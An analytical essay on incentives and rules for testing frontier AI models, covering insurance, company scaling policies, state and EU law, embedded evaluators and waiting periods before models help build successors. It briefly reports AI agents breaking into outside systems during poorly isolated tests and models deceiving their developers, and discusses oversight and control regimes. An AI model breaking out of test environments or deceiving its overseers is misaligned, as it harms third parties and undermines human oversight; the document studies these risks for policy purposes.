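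A developer that cares about its reputation also has a reason to find problems before outsiders do. But part of the damage from a serious accident would fall on its competitors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argues that it would harm the reputation of the whole AI industry. Each company therefore has less reason to prevent an accident than the industry as a whole does.

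Insurers have a more direct interest in test results, because they pay for the losses they cover. According to Trout, they can influence a company by charging it more if it is riskier, leaving it to pay part of each loss, monitoring its behaviour, or refusing cover unless it follows certain safety practices. An insurer could, for instance, require a test before each release and offer a lower premium after a clean result.

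But insurance also reduces the developer's own loss from an accident, which can make a test less attractive. Without insurance, the developer that bears a quarter of the loss ends up with 100 or −50 if it releases untested, and 100 or 0 if it tests first. If we ignore the duties that might follow a bad result, the test can only help. Now suppose an insurer that does not ask for tests will cover the developer's share for a premium of 15, which equals the expected loss. The developer can release untested and keep 85 for certain. Testing first is still worth 90 on average, but it carries a 10 per cent chance of getting nothing, so a cautious developer may prefer the certain 85.

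Bajtelsmit and Thistle analyse this effect for risk-averse people and firms. Those who don't know their own risk can insure at an average price, while those who discover a serious danger face higher costs. But the information also helps them choose the right precautions, and either effect can outweigh the other. Bajtelsmit and Thistle note that insurers often review premiums every year and charge more after losses, which preserves some of the incentive to be careful. This helps less with rare disasters, because there may be no earlier losses to review.

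Insurers have a mixed record in other industries. Trout cites cases in which they spread good safety practices and paid for research, but also cases in which they underpriced policies to win customers or encouraged companies to hide information. He argues that insurance could do most good for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, where ordinary market pressure is weak, but he does not expect this to happen without government action. He would prefer to require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes through a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He would not let a developer use an insurer that it alone owns. A joint insurer could compare test results from several developers and notice when one had skipped a test that the others had run. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it did not fund the research.

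## Rules on when tests are run and results reported

Lawsuits, customers and insurers can give a developer reasons to test, but the developer still chooses when. A rule can set a deadline by requiring the company to test its model or report its findings before a particular event, such as a release. Companies wrote the first such rules for themselves. The European Union and several American states have since added legal requirements, and in 2026 some developers asked for stricter requirements.

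### What sets off a test

The choice of event matters a great deal for Kestrel, the hypothetical model from the first section. Kestrel could guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure from 1 March, staff got access to it on 15 March, and customers got access on 15 April.

| Event that requires a test | When the developer tests Kestrel | What could still come to light late |
|---|---|---|
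| End of each quarter | 31 March | Harm in the first 16 days of staff use |
| Fourfold growth in training compute | Depends on the date of the last test | Abilities that come from fine-tuning or new tools |
| Approach to a capability threshold | When an early-warning test gives a high score | Dangers for which nobody has an early-warning test |
| Staff access | By 15 March | Theft or misbehaviour during training |
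| Release | By 15 April | Harm in a month of staff use |

A developer can learn that a model has crossed a capability threshold only by testing it, so crossing the threshold can't be what triggers the test. Companies therefore frequently run early-warning tests that need few resources, and start the more demanding tests when a model gets close to the threshold.

It also matters whether the rule requires a test to produce a result before release or only to have started by then. If a six-week trial begins on the day staff get Kestrel, it ends on 26 April, eleven days after the release.

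Nine of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 specify when or how often to run tests. The early versions specified this as a numerical amount of growth in "effective compute", which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Framework | Test after this growth in effective compute | Or after this much time | Months to reach the growth limit |
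|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4× | 3 months | 7.6 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2× | No limit | 3.8 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6× | 3 months of fine-tuning | 9.8 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4× | 6 months of fine-tuning and similar improvements | 7.6 |

The last column assumes that effective compute grows ninefold a year, an illustrative rate from the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At that rate, growth by a factor of *m* takes 12 × ln *m* / ln 9 months. If effective compute instead grew ninefold every six months, or 81-fold a year, each wait would halve. Unlike a calendar rule, then, a compute rule brings tests forward when development speeds up. But a developer can make a model more dangerous with little extra compute, for instance by connecting it to new tools, which is why most of these frameworks also had a time limit.

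In its online log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that it missed the three-month limit by three days in one 2024 round of evaluations, because its teams were improving their methods for drawing out what the model could do. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. Anthropic decided that testing every three months had put frequency ahead of thoroughness, and extended the interval to six months. The change can be worthwhile, since a weak test done on time may produce a false negative, but it also allows a new danger to go untested for up to three months longer.

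The versions that followed rely more on judgement. Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets dates for reports instead of tests. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as they stood no more than 30 days before publication. It must also publish a separate analysis of a model if it releases that model publicly and considers it significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. The same applies if it finds that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks of sabotage or of automated AI research than earlier models did. Anthropic then has 30 days to publish.

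Those 30 days start when the company reaches its conclusion. If staff start using such a model on 15 March and the company reaches its conclusion on 1 May, the analysis is due on 31 May, 77 days after the first use. The rule therefore makes Anthropic publish what it already knows sooner, but does little about a danger the company has not looked for. A finding about Kestrel's danger would not start the 30 days during internal use, because the rule for internal models leaves out biological and chemical weapons.

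Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, dropped the twofold rule. It covers new frontier models planned for release and major changes to existing ones, such as publishing their weights. It also covers agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are a substantial advance on what existed before. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, relies on early-warning tests. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company reviews a safety case before release, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, Google DeepMind also requires the review before large-scale internal use.

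Outsiders can't check a judgement-based rule as easily as a numerical one. Anthropic knew that it was three days late in 2024 because its policy gave a number. When a rule depends on a company deciding that a model is "significantly more capable", outsiders can't tell how late that decision was.

### If a rival moves first

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to pause development or deployment if its safeguards were not ready. The original commitment, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was to pause both if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place.

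Version 3 replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
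- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.
- If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

This list does not cover a close race with one careless rival, so Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case. The first two commitments also apply only if Anthropic has firm evidence about other companies' unreleased models, which it expects it will often lack. When it is uncertain about its rivals, it therefore has no duty to wait. It can still choose to wait, as it did in November 2026 when it postponed training its next model.

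Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the best models. This argument is serious when a rival is close behind, as the models of racing in an earlier section showed. But each company can make the same argument about the others and use their haste to justify not stopping.

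The policy contains some checks on this reasoning. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, must both approve the risk report. The report must also describe what Anthropic knows about its competitors and how that affected its conclusions.

OpenAI's version 2 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In its February 2025 version, Google DeepMind warned that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

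These clauses mainly affect what the company does with a test result, and none of them expressly cancels a test when a rival moves first. But a clause that lets the company go ahead despite a bad result also gives it less reason to wait for the result.

### Testing before staff use the model

Companies traditionally test products for safety before release because most products endanger the people who buy them. Car makers run crash tests before sale, and toy makers check for choking hazards. METR wants AI models tested before widespread internal use because waiting until release is too late for a product that can harm the public while it is still inside the company. It compares powerful AI with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which governments require strong security long before anyone deploys them.

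METR recommends that developers try to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, and avoid training it if their safeguards could not handle those abilities. Once staff use the model, developers should monitor that use. They should also tell the public how they make such decisions. METR still considers tests before release necessary, since they can catch the risk of misuse by customers.

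Apollo Research has made a related argument that a fault in an AI system that helps build its successor could spread to the successor before any outsider knew that either existed. If evaluators test only the model that reaches customers, they may be testing the product of a faulty process whose earlier stages nobody examined.

The four break-ins of 2026 strengthen METR's argument, but an early test would not necessarily have prevented them. At Anthropic and Google, the harm happened during tests that were poorly isolated from the internet. A rule that requires more tests earlier creates more chances for such accidents unless it also sets standards for the test environment.

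The benefit of testing earlier depends on how much of the harm would occur before release. In the running example, there is a 10 per cent chance of a defect that causes a loss of 600. If a fifth of that loss would occur during internal use, a perfect test before staff get the model saves 12 more, on average, than the same test just before release. If keeping the model from staff costs 2 a week, the developer should accept a delay of up to six weeks in giving them access. If only half of defects are already present in the early version, the limit falls to three weeks, and the developer must test again before release to find the rest.

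The main drawback of starting early is that tests must be repeated. If a company gave staff a new snapshot every two weeks and a full check took two weeks, its evaluators would always be testing models that the company was about to replace. The company could reduce this work by running light tests on every snapshot and full tests only when a snapshot differs clearly from the last one fully tested.

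Observer's opinion article *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues that strict checks belong at release and that development should continue at full speed. It notes that drug companies may study dangerous compounds in their laboratories and that regulators step in before the drugs reach pharmacies. The comparison works for a model whose only danger is misuse by customers. It works less well for an agent with access to the company's code and the internet, which, unlike a compound in a sealed vial, could break into other organizations' systems before it is released.

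In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers should make a safety case before continuing a large training run. Developers would then assess safety while they can still change the model easily. The proposal is consistent with OpenAI's Critical level, which requires safeguards during development. With Astra, a review midway through training might have given OpenAI more time to prepare those safeguards. However, such a safety case would rest partly on forecasts, and failures that appear only in long sessions of real work would still surface later.

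### What the law requires

The strictest legal rules are in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, a detailed guide that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require companies to publish their plans and results.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed by release | Safety framework, risk assessment and a model report to the EU's AI Office | Published safety framework and public report on the model | Published safety framework and public report on the model |
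| Time for evaluators | 20 working days as a guide for most tests | No minimum | No minimum |
| Incident report due | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Start date | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

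Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which makes developers' practices public but doesn't set a safety standard for their models.

The EU's Code comes closest to requiring tests throughout development. Developers who sign it agree to run lighter tests at points they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or number of people with access, and fuller evaluations before the model goes on the market. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the developer searched early enough and found nobody qualified. The Code suggests 20 working days for testing, whereas Apollo had three days with Astra. That difference alone doesn't show that OpenAI broke the Code, because the figure is only indicative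 and other teams also tested Astra.

California lets developers set many of their own rules and penalizes them for breaking those rules. According to the text of SB 53 quoted by METR, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that covers, among other things, how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A developer must also publish its report on a new model no later than the model's release, so Kestrel's developer could not have withheld a bad result until 1 May. However, the law would not have required the developer to run the relevant test if it had never promised to do so.

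Developers must also send California's emergency services office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This gives the government, but not the public, earlier evidence about unreleased models.

A developer can respond by promising less in its legal documents than in its voluntary ones. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that this framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment, a criticism the blogger thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break or rewrite its 30-day rule for internal models without breaking California law.

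The deadlines for reporting incidents start when the developer discovers the incident, so they can speed up disclosure but not discovery. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have required OpenAI to inform the Australian agency by 27 August, two weeks before it did, and a 72-hour limit would have required it by 15 August.

Many incidents may also fall outside the definitions. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer in ways that show a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. An agent that entered a government website and hurt nobody might not qualify under either. Reports go to a state office, and the law does not guarantee the affected organisation an early warning.

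The maximum fines differ widely. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A $1 million fine would be about 0.001 per cent of that. Such a fine would do little to deter a company that gains more than $1 million from each day of an earlier launch, though the company could also lose customers or be sued over a violation. Under the EU's rule, a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined $1.5 billion.

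### Who lets the evaluators in

A legal duty to test achieves little if the developer alone decides who can examine the model. In the United States and Britain, government institutes test frontier models under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Voluntary agreements can give evaluators access before the release decision, but a developer in a hurry can legally offer them less time or a weaker version of the model.

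The White House accord of that September is also voluntary. It asks for four layers of oversight: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single method of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and a narrow test and still meet the accord's wording. The first two layers could help companies find evidence sooner when it is already in their records. Anthropic had such evidence for three months before it read the records.

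Embedded evaluators work inside the company for long periods. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's September 2026 proposal for a permanent outside team with access like that of employees. The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

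In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may question those redactions in public without revealing the withheld information.

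Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic plans three levels of access, with METR at the third and highest. At the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. At the second, they get more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, is at the lowest level, and in mid-October it was reviewing one chapter of a risk report from August. A review two months after a report can improve the next report, but it is too late to affect decisions based on the original.

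The formal external review in Anthropic's policy has a similar weakness. Anthropic must send the risk report to the reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments may therefore arrive 37 days after the board received the report, and after the chief executive has approved it. The review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for one. Anthropic says it is working towards finishing the review before the board sees the report, which would make the findings much more useful for the decision.

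Embedded evaluators can avoid this delay because they see evidence as it appears. They can notice that nobody has scheduled a test, or that a warning has reached only the staff on call. METR used internal data and staff interviews to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. An evaluator with a few days of access to a finished model would not have had either. But METR is not allowed to see model architecture, legally privileged material or customer data. Without customer data, it is badly placed to discover harms that appear only in customers' conversations.

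The size of the team is another limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established practice. Six people who each read 100 records a day would need 235 working days to read the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic searched in July. Yet Anthropic found its three incidents within about a day of starting that search. Even a small team of evaluators could therefore do a lot if it has the right to run its own searches and knows what to look for.

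The independence of outside evaluators is harder to secure. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, although a person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic later became more open. Developers also choose their evaluators. METR has asked for private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. If a law required these conditions, evaluators would not have to negotiate for them with the company they are examining.

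### Amodei's proposals for mandatory tests

Amodei writes in his June 2026 essay that in 2023 and 2024, Anthropic saw a high risk that detailed laws would miss the real dangers and create pointless paperwork. It supported transparency laws first, so that the evidence they produced could guide stricter ones. He now thinks there is enough evidence, mainly because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, and wants rules modelled on those for aircraft.

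Under the June proposal, a qualified third party would test the most capable models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

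According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the draft framework that Anthropic published with the essay would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect.

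The June proposal focused on release. In November, Amodei called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that build their successors, and limits on the pace of development. Mathur reports that companies would have to assess the risks to alignment, monitoring and security before they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Regulators could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. They could also stop a model that crossed a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security. A waiting period before new models help develop their successors would give evaluators more time.

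The move from June to November matters most for dangers that arise inside a company. A test before release finds Kestrel's ability by 15 April, and an assessment before internal use could find it by 15 March. An assessment before training can only predict it, since there is no model to test yet, but it could show that the company has no secure place to keep the weights. Mandatory tests would also cover developers that would otherwise skip a test because the result might oblige them to act. Neither proposal would do much to reduce harms that depend on how millions of people use a model.

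A test result is also more valuable when a regulator can block the release. In the running example, a developer that bears only a tenth of the loss would ignore a bad result, but a regulator that stopped the release because of it would prevent the loss of 600.

### Objections to compulsory tests

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes two objections to the November plan from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He argues that the plan would give officials the power to shut down AI systems but includes little about who would control those officials. He also argues that it would let the leading companies, which can afford large legal teams, write rules that keep others out.

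The suspension of Claude Fable 5, on disputed evidence and without a full public explanation, lends some support to the first objection. To address this worry, Amodei proposes in his June essay that the power to block should cover only the four named risks, and he asks for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Requiring officials to publish their reasons for each order, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would help more than a general promise of fairness. Letting officials act only after a licensed tester has reported would also require them to have evidence before they intervene, but it would slow them down in an emergency.

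On the second objection, the thresholds in Anthropic's draft would exempt most start-ups, but larger companies would still have an advantage among those covered. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year would use 4 per cent of revenue at a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.04 per cent at one that takes in $50 billion. Shared tests would narrow that gap. If six developers split the price of the software flaws for EquiStamp's hard cyber test, each would pay about $170,000 to $330,000 instead of $1 million to $2 million. Anthropic would have to change less than its rivals under rules based on its own practice, which is a reason to look closely at the details of its drafts.

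By Calvin's account, a draft Anthropic bill that leaked in October 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. In the November essay, as quoted by thezvi, Amodei instead wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and says that compliance should not protect a company from liability for harm it causes through carelessness. The liability condition matters for testing because a company that could escape liability by passing the required tests would have little reason to run any others.

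thezvi supports most of the proposals but doubts that they can bind an unwilling company. He expects that a developer could satisfy the wording of a duty to publish risk reports while revealing very little, and he notes that the major companies already test before release, often with outside help, without any guarantee that a bad result has consequences. Independent audits would help only if the auditor could reject a report. Embedded evaluators are a partial answer to the first problem, because they can compare what a report says with what they have seen.

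Rules made too early may also require the wrong tests. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature rules, and even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed. He also thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop. He proposes treating early commitments like the first version of a product, which companies try out and revise, and he advises policymakers to encourage fast revision instead of choosing between detailed rules and waiting. Anthropic's change from three months to six is one such revision.

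Revision becomes a problem when a company weakens a rule just as the rule begins to constrain it. Outsiders could judge this better if the company published, with every change, the test results it had at the time, including those for unreleased models. A law can reduce the problem by specifying what the developer must know before it trains, uses or releases a model, and leaving the choice of test to technical bodies that can update it every few months. Anthropic's draft would have the size thresholds reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced by measures of capability, because developers will probably need less computing power over time to build a dangerous model.

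## Deadlines and waiting periods

Some rules set a length of time instead of specifying an event. A deadline limits how long a developer or regulator may wait for evidence, so it can force a decision before a slow test has finished. A waiting period sets a minimum time before the next step, such as using a new model in research. This leaves time for a slow test, but the wait adds no evidence if nobody runs one.

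In an earlier example, each week of tests cost 4 and had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a defect if there was one. A developer that bore the whole loss from a defect did best by testing for up to five weeks. A two-week deadline would make it release the model with a 6.6 per cent chance of a defect, instead of 3.5 per cent after five weeks. A ten-week waiting period would add five weeks of testing, which would cost 20 and reduce the average loss by 11.8.

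A waiting period helps more when the developer would otherwise release early. A developer that bears a quarter of the loss gains only 1 from the first week of tests, so it would release immediately. If it had to wait five weeks anyway, testing would cause no further delay, and each defect it found would save it 50. Society would gain about 14 after subtracting the 20 lost by waiting. If the developer ran no tests, perhaps because a bad result would bring expensive duties, society would lose the 20 and gain nothing.

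### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Drug approval offers decades of evidence on the effects of deadlines. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish most reviews by a target date. The original targets were six months for priority drugs and twelve for the rest. The FDA can meet a target by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence, so the deadline doesn't force it to approve anything.

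Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then later had more safety problems.

| What happened after approval | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
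| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups. If 2 per cent of the other drugs were later withdrawn, a ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10 per cent of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. At the ends of the interval, that share would be 2.6 or 36 per cent, so the study provides much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

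FDA officials disputed the data in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the study, and the journal printed a correction in July 2008. The original ratios are therefore rough at best. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found that decisions clustered before deadlines and that the drugs involved had more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines left less time for the last stage of deliberation.

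Neither study could randomize approval dates. Drugs with evidence that is hard to assess may take longest to review and so reach a decision close to the deadline, and some of these drugs might have caused problems no matter when the FDA approved them.

### Trials postponed until after approval

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can also approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, if the company agrees to confirm the benefit in a later trial. In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had unfinished confirmatory trials. Trials for 35 of those 104 (34 per cent) had passed their original completion dates, four of them by between five and almost twelve years.

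Since Congress changed the law in December 2022, the FDA can require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress about every six months, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

Companies have an incentive to let these trials run late because they earn money once a product is on sale, whether or not the trial finishes, and a bad result could end those earnings. An AI developer that releases a model while a test is still running has the same incentive. A possible remedy, based on the American reform, is to start the test before release, set a date for the result, and decide beforehand what happens if the result is late. The finding about deadlines is also relevant to a company with a fixed launch date, especially if a serious problem turns up in the final week before launch.

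The size of these effects in drug approval can't be applied to AI releases. FDA reviewers work for the government and start from finished clinical trials, while an AI developer often judges its own tests while they are still running. A drug also stays chemically the same for years, whereas a developer may replace a model within months, so a test result that arrived five years late would describe a model nobody used any more. Developers can also withdraw an online model within hours, which reduces the harm from a late result.

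### Anthropic's 14-day wait

In November 2026, Anthropic adopted a waiting period, which Amodei announced in the same essay as the six-week pretraining delay. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Research on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones.

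Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. He compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would give people time to study each model before it helps build the next and keep that cycle from speeding up out of control. According to Freedom Bunker, a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei describes Anthropic's shorter wait as an experiment that the company may lengthen. He argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, The Straits Times reports.

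The rule covers only one use of a model. If Kestrel, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, finished training on 15 March, a 14-day wait would end on 29 March. A 60-day wait would last until 14 May, long enough for a six-week trial with novices to finish. But neither wait would stop the developer from releasing Kestrel on 15 April, before the trial was over. The rule also wouldn't have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during tests and other internal work.

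Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days even if a test is still running. Under the longer version, the agency could extend the wait to keep a model out of capability research until a slow test had finished. Officials could also use that power badly, so Le Pogam's question about who controls the regulator matters here too.

The exemption for safety work is sensible because researchers have to use a model to find out whether it is safe. But safety work and capability work overlap. Teaching a model to check its own code might reduce dangerous mistakes and also make the model better at building its successor. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt and that outsiders can't see whether it follows the rule. METR's evaluators inside Anthropic could check some of this if they had records of which model each research project used.

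### How much time the wait buys

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait grossly inadequate. He thinks developers need to stop, not just slow down a little. For the sake of argument, he assumes Anthropic will need six more generations of models once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days, even if all capability research stopped during each one.

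AI research wouldn't stop during a waiting period, because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. They compare this with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing; 126 days is about a third of a year.

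A waiting period works like a lag on the AI models that a company uses for research. The AI Futures Project has proposed such a lag, using nine months as an example. Gan studies the same rule in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where it takes a 21-month lag to delay development by up to a year. The AI Futures Project's model and Gan's differ in many ways, but in both, a 60-day wait delays development by well under a year.

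These calculations measure only how much later superintelligence arrives, and delaying it is only one purpose of the wait. A delay of 37 days could still be worthwhile if evaluators used each 14-day wait to find a fault that a model would otherwise have passed on to its successor. Whether they could depends on how long their tests take.

| Test or discovery | Time needed | Fits in 14 days? | Fits in 60 to 90 days? |
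|---|---|---|---|
| Automated comparison with an older model | Days | Yes | Yes |
| Check for one dangerous skill | A few days to two weeks, longer if something worrying turns up | Only if nothing worrying turns up | Yes |
| External tests at the length the EU's Code suggests | 20 working days | No | Yes |
| Six-week trial with novices | 42 days, plus preparation and analysis | No | Yes, if preparation starts early |
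| Abilities as hard to find as some of GPT-4's | About two months | No | Barely in 60 days, yes in 90 |
| Failures that appear only in long sessions of real work | Unknown | Only if staff use the model meanwhile | More likely, on the same condition |
| Effects of use by millions of people | Months or years after release | No | No |

A developer can make better use of the 14 days by testing snapshots during training and having external evaluators ready on the first day. The developer also needs time to act on the results, and a test that finishes on day 13 leaves one day to study them and repair the model. Fifty days passed between OpenAI's announcement that it was holding back GPT-6.1 and its release of GPT-6.2. Four weeks of external tests followed by a repair of that length would take 78 days, which fits within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

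Frequent releases would put more pressure on evaluators. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If each advanced the frontier and started its own 60-day wait, all four waits would overlap. The same evaluators would have to divide their time among the models, so each model would get much less than 60 days of work.

### A limit that adapts to evidence

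Any fixed number of days will be too long for some models and too short for others. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a limit that changes as evidence arrives. The paper's model includes two kinds of learning that earlier sections treated separately: learning by doing, as more people use a technology or its developer improves it, and learning by waiting, as time passes. Some evidence may need both, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for long enough.

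In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it can't scale back down later. This makes learning by doing risky, while learning by waiting delays the benefits if the technology is good. The firm may gain more from success than society does, or suffer less from harm. It knows at least as much as the regulator, who doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or what else it might learn.

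Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution is a cap on scale in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were in charge of the technology and had only its own evidence. The cap rises faster after good news and slows or stops rising after bad news. Below the cap, the firm can choose any scale without paying a tax or penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better result across everything the firm might learn or want. If the firm has no extra information and expands up to the cap, society gets the same result as it would with the regulator in charge. If the firm stays below the cap, it may have seen bad news that the regulator has missed, or it may want to keep its options open. Any reason strong enough to hold the firm back is also good enough for society, because the firm is keener to expand than society is.

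A tax on each step of development doesn't give the same protection as a hard cap. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) examines the worst case under such a tax. The firm keeps growing slightly more optimistic because no disaster has occurred, so it continues when a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. In the paper's analysis, the potential damage has no upper limit without a hard cap. The developer's and society's interests also diverge in the running example, where a developer that bears a quarter of the loss would release a model with a 30 per cent chance of a defect, expecting to gain 55, while society would expect to lose 80.

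The adaptive cap is also time-consistent, meaning that the regulator has no reason to abandon it later. A regulator with a fixed 60-day rule may be tempted to waive it if strong evidence on day 20 shows that a model is harmless, or to extend it if a danger appears on day 59. Developers that expect this may spend the time lobbying for a waiver. An adaptive cap already includes the response to new evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if a technology has a limited number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only policy that is both robust and time-consistent.

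They also consider the case where waiting makes the technology safer, for instance because researchers develop protections. The same kind of cap is still best, as long as the regulator accounts for this improvement when setting the cap.

The policy with the best guarantee does not necessarily give the best result on average, and a regulator that knew a lot about what firms were likely to learn might do better with another policy. The cap also requires officials who can measure how far a company has gone and reliably stop it from going further. For AI models used only inside a company, that would take something like evaluators embedded there. If the regulator learns nothing, it has no new evidence for adjusting its policy, however much the firm knows.

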